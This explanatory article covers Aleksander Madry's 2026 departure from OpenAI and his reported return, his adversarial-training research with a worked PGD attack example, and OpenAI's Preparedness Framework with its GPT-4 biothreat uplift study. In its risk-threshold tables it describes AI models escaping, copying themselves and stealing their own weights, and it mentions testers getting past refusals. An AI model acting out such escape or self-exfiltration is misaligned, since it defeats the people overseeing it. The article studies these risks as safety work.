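# Aleksander Madry's departure from OpenAI in May 2026 and his return

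## What happened in May 2026, and what is preparedness at OpenAI?

Aleksander Madry (Mądry in Polish) is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was the first head of preparedness at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Preparedness is OpenAI's name for testing its models for catastrophic risks and deciding what protection they need before release. On Thursday 21 May 2026, Madry announced in a "personal update" on the social network X that he was leaving the company after almost three years. OpenAI had moved him from preparedness to a research job 22 months earlier, in July 2024. In late October 2026, news outlets began to report that he was going back to OpenAI.

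Coverage in May attributed the exit to what Madry planned to do next. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, a one-paragraph summary of a report by the technology site The Verge, said he intended to start a venture on the economic implications of AI. *Aleksander Madry Leaves OpenAI to Focus on AI's Economic Impact*, from the newsletter site AI Prompt Packs, described the subject as AI's effect on the economy and labor markets. Neither outlet reported any criticism of OpenAI from Madry, about safety or anything else. That is weak evidence of whether he had complaints, since executives seldom air them in a farewell post, but these reports don't support calling the exit a protest.

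In an early report of the return, the Argentine newspaper La Nación wrote on 23 October 2026, in *Prioridad central* (2026), that Madry, who had resigned in May, would work alongside Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 1 November, the Polish business site Money.pl reported in *Polak wraca do giganta AI* (2026) that he "is returning" to work on the dangers that AI brings. The next day, in the headline of a second article, *Nikt nie jest przygotowany* (2026), the site described him as already back. On 8 November, Wirtualna Polska wrote in *Prof. Mądry o sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) that he had recently returned to look after the safety of the most powerful models. A change of tense between two headlines is weak evidence for a starting date, so the timeline below gives the dates of the reports but not of his first day of work.

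### What the coverage got wrong

Both AIChief and AI Prompt Packs wrote that OpenAI had reassigned Madry "last summer". In May 2026 that would mean the summer of 2025, which is a year too late. Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024) dates from 24 July 2024, and it quotes a post of the previous day in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Madry was working on a new research project. CNBC had the same news, in a story that ran as NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. According to CNBC's sources the company had taken him out of the post the week before and given him a job on AI reasoning. (A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers.)

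The slip could have happened if a writer relied on old coverage, or on something derived from it, and carried over a "last summer" that was once correct. AIChief's summary calls Madry one of OpenAI's "top safety executives" and mentions a role in "AI reasoning", and both phrases also appear in CNBC's July 2024 story. It is unclear whether The Verge made the mistake or AIChief introduced it while summarizing. OpenAI also left little public record for anyone checking the date. Obsolete noted in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* that the company removed Madry without a public announcement. The news came out through The Information's exclusive, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, and Altman's post appeared the same day.

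Madry kept working at OpenAI for nearly two years after he was moved out of his safety post. He may have minded the move all that time, but the dates alone don't suggest that he resigned over it. They would if the move had happened in summer 2025, less than a year before he resigned.

Some accounts also mistakenly said he headed preparedness for nearly three years, which is roughly how long he was at OpenAI in total. He led the Preparedness team for about nine months, counting from when OpenAI announced it in October 2023 to when it reassigned him in July 2024. Another version of Reuters' July 2024 story cited The Information's report that he had set up the team in 2023.

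The website AI Prompt Packs, which misdated Madry's change of job, said his departure added to the debate about OpenAI's commitment to safety and reflected tension inside the company between building more capable models and studying their dangers. That tension may well exist, but the site's only evidence for it was Madry's change of job and his departure. The site also said his turn to economics suggested that AI's most pressing problems might be economic, at least in the near term, with catastrophe a more distant concern. Five months later he was reportedly on his way back to OpenAI to work on AI's dangers, which fits poorly with that interpretation.

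### What the terms mean

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as stronger ones appear. Safety testing concentrates on these models because new abilities, including dangerous ones, tend to appear in them first, before anyone has much experience of how people will use those abilities.

OpenAI uses **catastrophic risk** to mean a risk that could kill or gravely injure very many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that helped someone start an epidemic would meet this definition, but a chatbot that gave one user bad medical advice would not, even if the user died. Headlines that call Madry OpenAI's former head of safety therefore make his job sound broader than it was. He was responsible for catastrophic risks, which left out much of what people usually mean by chatbot safety.

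A company **safety framework** is a written policy that sets out in advance what the company will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. Companies write it early because, once they have a finished model and competitors close behind, they have strong motives to decide that the model is safe enough. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025.

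Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. Staff test the model and compare the results with the framework's capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability such as "High" and "Critical". If the model reaches a threshold, the framework requires specified safeguards. The company might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, or tighten security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could use to run it without the company's controls. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the test results and advises leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the committee's leadership rotates, with one-year terms.

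The committee advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions. OpenAI also runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy, so outsiders depend heavily on what the company discloses to judge how well the process works. Much of that disclosure comes in the **system card**, the report a company publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Other researchers can use it to look for gaps in the testing, though the company chooses what goes into it.

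A biography of Madry that CNBC quoted described the Preparedness team's task as "tracking, evaluating, forecasting, and helping protect against catastrophic risks related to frontier AI models". That is a wide remit, since forecasting involves models that do not exist yet. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters in July 2024 that the team helped to evaluate the models' readiness for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The biography is the more useful guide to what Madry took on because it is more specific about the tasks and the dangers.

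In news reports, "preparedness" can mean the work, the team that does it or the policy that governs it, and a change to the team need not end the work. After a later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the team, the spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. In the summer of 2026, between Madry's departure and his reported return, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the move as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputes the report and maintains that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the Financial Times is right about the team, OpenAI may still be testing its models for catastrophic risks.

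### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Madry joins OpenAI |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces the Preparedness team, with Madry as its head |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first Preparedness Framework |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Madry to a research job; the news comes out on 23 July |
| April 2025 | OpenAI rewrites the Preparedness Framework |
| 21 May 2026 | Madry announces on X that he is leaving |
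| July 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI disputes this |
| 23 October 2026 | La Nación reports that Madry is going back to OpenAI |
| 1–8 November 2026 | Money.pl and Wirtualna Polska report the return in Poland |

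## Who is Aleksander Madry, and why did OpenAI hire him?

Before joining OpenAI, Madry was an academic known for fast algorithms on networks and for training image classifiers to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. His work on classifiers is the more likely reason OpenAI hired him, but this is a guess based on his record.

### From Wrocław to MIT

Madry comes from Wrocław in Poland and studied at the university there in the mid-2000s. According to *Doing machine learning the right way*, a 2020 MIT News profile, he chose computer science because he wanted to program his own video games. He then took a few classes on the theory of algorithms with friends and fell in love with the subject. He graduated with a double major in physics and computer science, then did his doctorate at MIT under Michel Goemans and Jonathan Kelner.

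Several of his early papers concern the maximum flow problem, which is to find how much can pass at once from one point to another through a network of pipes or roads with limited capacities. In *Electrical Flows, Laplacian Systems, and Faster Approximation of Maximum Flow in Undirected Graphs* (2011), Madry, Kelner, Paul Christiano, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng treated the network as an electrical circuit. Their method computes how current would spread through it, raises the resistance of the overloaded links, and repeats until the current comes close to the maximum flow. The method is fast because the currents are the solution to a system of linear equations of a type that computers can solve very quickly. Madry's web page lists a best paper award for this work and three more for other papers between 2010 and 2013.

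After finishing his doctorate in 2011, he spent a year at Microsoft Research New England and about three years on the faculty of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He joined MIT in 2015 and soon turned to machine learning. Deep learning "seemed to work, but no one actually understood how and why," he told MIT News.

By March 2023 Madry held three MIT posts, according to his witness biography for a congressional hearing that month (US Congress, 2023). He was the Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing, director of the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-lead of the MIT AI Policy Forum. He and his colleagues had founded the center to build machine-learning tools ready for real use, for example in cars or hospitals. In July 2024 NBC Connecticut reported that he was on leave from the center and the forum. His web page doesn't reliably show when the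 leave ended, because in August 2026, three months after he announced that he was leaving OpenAI, it still said he was on leave from MIT and spending that time at OpenAI.

### Adversarial training

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. An attacker might change many pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a classifier that labeled the original correctly now labels it a dog. The attacker finds these changes by calculating how each pixel affects the model's output.

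By 2017 researchers had proposed many defenses, but most came with no clear statement of which attacks they would stop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the guarantee they wanted, which was that no change within a stated limit should fool the model. (The five authors are in alphabetical order, so Madry's place at the front is no sign of who did most of the work.) They expressed the goal as a problem with two parts:

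$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each image $x$ has a correct label $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the pairs $(x,y)$ come. The attacker changes an image by $\delta$, chosen from a set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Everything after the "min" is the average loss when an attacker alters every image in the most damaging way allowed, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make this as small as possible. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on unaltered images. In most of the paper's experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ contained every alteration that changed no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount,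 $\varepsilon$.

The "max" is the attacker's half of the problem. To solve it approximately, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, this gives the direction of change, brighter or darker, that would raise the loss.
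3. Move every pixel by a fixed step, $\alpha$, in that direction.
4. If any pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Go back to the second step, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ rounds, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its sign for each pixel, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection. Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images, then updates the model on the altered images with their correct labels. As the model changes, the attack has to start afresh.

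Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and a classifier computes the score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.4$. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The image is a cat and its score is 0.4, so the classifier is right. The attacker may change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, in steps of $\alpha = 0.07$, and for simplicity starts from the original image. For a cat, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which rises as the score falls. The attacker therefore raises the loss by darkening the first pixel and brightening the second.

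After one step, the pixels are 0.53 and 0.57 and the score is 0.05, so the classifier still outputs "cat". The next step takes the pixels to 0.46 and 0.64. Both are now 0.14 from where they began, so the projection moves them back to 0.5 and 0.6. The score there is −0.1, and the classifier outputs "dog". The loss has risen from 0.51 to 0.74.

The defender then makes one training update on the altered image, with a learning rate of 1, which changes the classifier's three numbers from 3, −2 and −0.4 to about 3.262, −1.685 and 0.125. The altered image's score rises to about 0.75, so this attack no longer works. The gradient's signs stay the same from one round to the next in a classifier this simple, but they can change in a deep network, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

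This might not have worked on real networks, because the loss has many separate peaks around each image, and PGD could easily climb a low one and miss a much higher one nearby. To check, the researchers took five test images from each of their two datasets and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, so the researchers concluded that a model trained against PGD should also resist other attacks that use gradients. The experiments didn't prove this, and the researchers acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. They also found that a network must be larger to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images accurately. Very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

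### The results, then and now

The two datasets were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. On MNIST the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see.

| Accuracy reported in 2017 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
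|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, strongest attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Without adversarial training, the MNIST network's accuracy fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack much weaker than PGD, so 89.3% was a very large improvement. The defense worked less well on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about eight points, and the strongest attack still made the model misclassify images more than half the time. Mądry and colleagues called the model's robustness "still far from satisfactory".

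These figures held up better than those for many later defenses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on 49 published models. All but one did worse than reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One MNIST defense fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The models from Madry's group lost only three points on CIFAR-10 and about one on MNIST, to 44.04% and 88.50%. Several newer defenses whose creators had claimed record robustness were weaker than the group's CIFAR-10 model.

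AutoAttack also makes it possible to compare that model fairly with recent ones. The best CIFAR-10 result is now 75.28%, against the same size of alteration. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record to that figure from 73.71% by blocking small variations in the internal signals of a model that had already gone through adversarial training. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported that the MeanSparse model was still at the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such tests. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in that comparison date from 2024, so there may be better results since then that it doesn't include. The MeanSparse model classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. For MNIST, the highest figure in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests was 93.96%.

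This small test remains unsolved after nine years, which is a little odd given how far AI has advanced elsewhere. The test itself may be part of the reason. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and extrapolated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. From a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that people would level off at about the same point, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer look like what their labels say. Matching human accuracy with the methods of 2024 would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That estimate is an extrapolation far beyond anything they trained, and a better method could make it irrelevant.

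Madry's group also studied the cause of adversarial examples, which many researchers had treated as flaws or statistical accidents. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), with Madry as last author, traced them to patterns in the data that help to identify an object but that a tiny alteration can reverse. The researchers altered CIFAR-10 photographs so that an ordinary classifier would mistake each for another class, then relabeled the photographs to match the mistake. A photograph that still looked like a cat to a person might now be labeled as a dog. A new classifier trained on these images alone correctly classified 63.3% of normal test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, which gave every image of one class the same wrong label, the figure was 43.7%. The invisible alterations must therefore carry real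 information about what dogs and cats look like in photographs. The experiment suggests that a model trained only for accuracy will pick up fragile patterns because they improve its accuracy, though Ilyas and colleagues noted that it doesn't rule out other causes of adversarial examples.

### How this resembles preparedness

Preparedness is also about the worst case. Testing how a chatbot behaves with ordinary customers shows little about what a determined person could get out of it, just as 95.2% accuracy on normal photographs doesn't show how accurate an image classifier is under attack. Worst-case tests of either kind of model can also mislead. If an attack on a classifier fails, the classifier may be safe or the attack may be weak, and Croce and Hein's results show how often researchers mistook a weak attack for a strong defense. Similarly, if a language model gives no useful help with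 a biological weapon in a test, the testers may not have asked well enough. This comparison is an inference. The 2017 paper is about image classifiers, and the news reports on Madry's post at OpenAI don't connect it with that research.

The similarity between the two problems is limited. In the image problem, one line of mathematics defines everything the attacker is allowed to do, and a program can immediately check whether an attack has succeeded. Nobody can list everything that people might do with a language model, or safely test whether its advice could start an epidemic. An adversarial example also does harm by leading a model to a wrong answer, whereas a model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous because its answers are right. And while going from 44% to 75% is good progress on a benchmark, a safeguard that failed a quarter of the time against a skilled attacker would be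 poor protection against a catastrophe.

### Joining OpenAI, and five days in November 2023

Madry joined OpenAI in May 2023, according to *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023), a short item in The Verge based on reporting by The Information. The last MIT course on his web page is from spring 2023, which fits this date. So does "almost three years" at the company by 21 May 2026, which would put his start in late May 2023 or soon after.

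According to The Verge, Madry formed a team to deal with AI risks only after he joined OpenAI, and the company announced the Preparedness team about five months after his arrival. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI hired him for that job. He was a natural choice for it because he had spent several years studying how models fail when someone deliberately tries to make them fail, and had run a center devoted to making machine learning dependable enough to use. He also had some experience explaining the subject to governments through the policy forum and his work with Congress.

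He had led the new team for only a few weeks when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. That night Madry and two other senior researchers told associates that they had resigned too, The Information reported. The other two were Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, and Szymon Sidor, who had been at the company for seven years. The Information saw the resignations as a sign of "immense disappointment" among some employees and as evidence of long-standing divisions over safety practices.

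The timing suggests that Madry left in support of Altman, as does The Information's description of him the following year as Altman's "onetime ally". This is relevant to his later exit because the person in charge of evaluating catastrophic risks had already walked out of OpenAI once, apparently in protest at the removal of its chief executive rather than at the company's handling of those risks.

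Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported the next morning. Madry also went back, since he was still head of preparedness in July 2024, and Pachocki later became chief scientist. In some accounts, all three researchers returned within days, which fits the speed of Altman's return, but the date of Madry's return is less certain than that of his resignation.

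## What did the Preparedness team do under Madry?

In the nine months Madry ran it, the Preparedness team wrote OpenAI's first policy on when a model is too dangerous to release or to keep developing. The policy was stricter in some respects than the one its rival Anthropic had published three months earlier, but it left OpenAI to judge its own models. The team also tested whether GPT-4, then the company's best model, helped people find out how to make a biological weapon. The test found a small effect, and researchers still disagree about whether it was more than chance.

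### The founding of the team

OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 as part of its contribution to the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the company named Madry as leader and asked the team to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Some of this testing would be red teaming, in which staff attack their own company's model to find weaknesses. OpenAI also asked the team to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which it published two months later as the Preparedness Framework.

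The team started small. An OpenAI employee's post on a forum for effective altruists, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, mentions only two early members, Tejal and Kevin. They are probably Tejal Patwardhan and Kevin Liu, the first two names listed on the GPT-4 experiment. According to a Washington Post interview that ran in IBJ as *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI*, by December Madry was hiring national security experts and wanted recruits who would ask themselves, "How can I be most ingenious in my evilness?" He was also opening talks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

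OpenAI also held a public contest for plausible but unusual ways to misuse AI, offering $25,000 in credits for using its models for each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people entered. The winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country and interfering with patients' doses of medicine. About 70% of entrants stressed that models could make malicious people more persuasive, a danger already on OpenAI's list.

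OpenAI had two other safety teams at the time. Safety Systems dealt with the products people were already using. Superalignment, which OpenAI closed in May 2024, looked for ways to control future AI far more capable than humans. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. In his December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), Madry said his own team worried about bad people using AI to do harm, while Superalignment worried about AI that was itself bad and would harm people.

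Madry described Safety Systems as guarding against bad people who exploit OpenAI's models, and he described Preparedness in almost the same way. The main difference was that Safety Systems handled everyday misuse of current models, while Preparedness handled catastrophes that the next models might make possible. Preparedness also tested whether a model could escape and copy itself, a danger that doesn't depend on human misuse. Under the framework, the team was responsible for measuring dangers and then collecting proposed safeguards, for which it relied heavily on Safety Systems, Superalignment and the company's security staff.

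### How the first framework worked

OpenAI released the 27-page policy on 18 December 2023 as *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It required the team to score frontier models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, one of which was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). A model at Low adds little to what people can already do. In CBRN, for instance, it is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. The higher levels, in simplified form, were these:

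| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time they need for key tasks | Finds valuable ways into well-protected systems without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
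| CBRN | Gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Lets an expert develop a new threat, or lets someone with basic training create a threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or does the whole job with laboratory equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can get almost anyone to act against their own interest |
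| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended research work that is a significant step toward improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, steals its own weights, or does AI research entirely alone |

In October OpenAI had called the last category "autonomous replication and adaptation". It later widened the category to include AI research, explaining that a model able to do that work alone could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle of self-improvement. The team also had to keep looking for dangers outside the four categories.

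Each category had two scores, one before and one after "mitigation", OpenAI's word for safeguards. For the first, the team had to test the most dangerous version of the model it could produce, such as one with extra training for the misuse in question and nothing to make it refuse. It then repeated the tests with the safeguards in place. Safeguards may not survive the theft of a model's weights, so OpenAI had to tighten its security if a model scored High before mitigation, regardless of its score after mitigation.

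OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below in every category after mitigation, and could continue developing it only if its scores after mitigation were High or below in every category. Work to make a model safer could continue even at Critical. If a model scored Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone told it to.

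OpenAI promised to run the tests before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute" had more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method that get more out of the same chips. Anthropic's policy called for tests at every fourfold increase. The French nonprofit SaferAI considered OpenAI's rule much safer, because language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, an important one, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. Most of a change like that could happen between tests if they were run only at every fourfold increase.

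The team reported every month to the company's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair sent the leadership a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decision. The board saw the documents and could reverse the decision. The leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, after consulting the board.

### One model from first test to decision

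Suppose OpenAI trains a model with eight times the effective compute of its predecessor. The team tests it at the start and after each doubling, then tests the finished model again with safeguards. The results are invented, but the rules come from the 2023 framework.

| Category | Start | 2× | 4× | 8×, before safeguards | 8×, after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
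| CBRN | Low | Low | Medium | **High** | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low |

At the 4× test, the CBRN score has risen to Medium, and the team forecasts High by the end of training. The forecast alone is enough reason to start work on stronger security, which OpenAI must have in place by the time the model reaches High.

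When training ends, the team makes a version that answers every biology question. Students who have taken one college course do far better with it than with a search engine, so the team proposes a score of High. The advisory group accepts the evidence, and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI then can't release the model but may keep developing it.

OpenAI first trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Testers soon find ways around the refusals, and the score stays at High. The company then adds monitoring and restricts detailed biology answers to customers it has checked. Limiting release to trusted users was one of the safeguards the framework allowed. In the next round of tests, the score falls to Medium. The chair recommends release, the chief executive approves it, and the board lets the decision stand.

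At the first High score, the chief executive could have decided that the students' results amounted only to Medium, because he had the final say on changes to the scorecard as well as on release. The advisory group couldn't have stopped him, since OpenAI stated that the leadership could decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". Only the board could have reversed his decision.

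### Criticism of the framework

Most outside reviewers were glad that the framework existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* described both the framework and Anthropic's policy as "net-positive". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework had exceeded his expectations. The Federation and Mowshowitz also had serious objections, as did SaferAI in its feedback to OpenAI.

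The most common complaint was that the thresholds were vague. Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance", the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, and a company facing an expensive safeguard would have a motive to choose the convenient reading. SaferAI wanted OpenAI to translate each level into the likelihood and severity of actual harm, as the nuclear industry does. One of its scenarios has an employee leak a model that a terrorist then uses to kill 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people. If the yearly chance of a leak were 1% and the chance of such an attack after a leak were 0.1%, the expected toll would be 800 deaths a year:

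$$0.01 \times 0.001 \times 80{,}000{,}000 = 800$$

Both probabilities are made up for the example, and nobody knows the real ones. If each could be ten times higher or lower, the answer could be anywhere from 8 to 80,000. A range that wide is little help in deciding whether to release a product, but people have to state their assumptions to calculate it, which they don't have to do to rate a risk "High".

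OpenAI had conceded much of this in advance. It called the framework's thresholds "speculative," promised to refine them, and labeled the document a beta. The science was very young, so exact numbers might have been falsely precise. The Federation also saw a danger that companies would tick boxes instead of using their judgment. Still, a loose threshold is least useful when a model is close to it and a launch date is near, which is when the threshold matters most.

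Some reviewers also thought the top thresholds came too late. Under one definition, a model reaches Critical autonomy when it can get its own weights out past OpenAI's security. The Federation observed that other safeguards may be worthless by then. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to stop whenever further training might plausibly produce a Critical model. The framework partly met this objection, since its rules applied to forecasts as well as test results. In one of OpenAI's examples, the team forecasts Critical cybersecurity risk six months ahead and the company acts at once. But the company responds by adding safeguards that bring the score down to High, after which training may continue, whereas Mowshowitz wanted it not to build the dangerous ability in the first place.

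Another problem was that OpenAI was evaluating itself. It picked the people who reviewed its tests and did not commit to publishing the scorecards. Before the framework was out, an audience member at Madry's December talk suggested that a panel made up only of OpenAI staff would have a selection bias. Madry answered that the panel would guide internal decisions and would also have outside input. He added that he disliked groupthink and that OpenAI planned to make some version of the monthly reports public. In the published framework, OpenAI promised independent audits but left their frequency to the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Both of the framework's worked examples include an audit only if OpenAI can find "qualified and effective auditors". SaferAI and Mowshowitz each asked for outside members on the advisory group, which would have addressed the problem more fully.

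Mowshowitz also objected that nobody below the board could block a release. He compared the arrangement to the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not veto. OpenAI's answer was the board's power to reverse decisions, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*. This was a real formal safeguard, but most of the directors who had dismissed Altman a month earlier had lost their seats as part of his return, and their successors would have needed some nerve to stop a launch. Madry told the Washington Post that he believed the board took the risks seriously. The rewritten *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 still let the leadership reject the advisory group's recommendations.

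The process was strained in its first year. Before the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI warned the advisory group that it would have limited time to analyze the test results, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. A representative denied that the company had skimped on the tests, but recalled that the staff concluded afterward, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson promised more time in future. The rushed review did not break the framework's rules, which set no minimum period for the advisory group's review.

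### The GPT-4 experiment

The team published its first large experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, on 31 January 2024. It wanted to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a large language model (LLM) than with the internet alone. The design closely matches a test sketched in the framework a month earlier. Its two groups of participants correspond to the Medium CBRN level, which is about help for experts, and the High level, which includes help for people with basic training.

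OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the scoring rules. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

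On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 didn't make people faster or more inventive, and participants rated the tasks about as difficult with it as without it. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

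The gap between experts and students is hard to interpret because the two groups used different models. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one and lost time trying to get around its refusals. Experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model refused less often.

### Was the effect real?

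The researchers ran a separate statistical test for each task, group and measure. Such a test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and by convention a result is significant if that probability is below 5%. Running many tests makes a false alarm likely. With ten independent tests and no real effect anywhere, the chance of at least one "significant" result is

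$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result would need a probability below 0.5%. None of OpenAI's results met the corrected standard. Each condition also had only 25 people, so an effect would have had to be very large to show up.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. Such corrections are meant to stop researchers from searching through unrelated comparisons for a lucky result, whereas this experiment had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have been significant. It also admitted that standard statistics guard against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger could do far more harm.

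Marcus was right about the main question, and the footnote is hard to reconcile with a reassuring headline. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He noted that more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it on each of the five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, that could have affected the result on every task. He also cited one stage at which four of 25 experts succeeded with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favorable to it would occur about 17% of the time.

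It would also be a mistake to pick the one significant test after seeing the data. The usual solution is to name the main test in advance and recruit more people, as Marcus recommended. GPT-4 without its refusals probably helped experts a little with finding information, but it is much less clear whether it helped students.

Nobody knew what a gain of 0.88 points meant in practice. The researchers used a score of 8 as a rough line for concern, but said they couldn't tell how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Under the framework, OpenAI could have rated GPT-4 Low because the gain was small and uncertain, or Medium because experts seemed to benefit, so the critics' complaint about vague thresholds applied to the first large test the team published.

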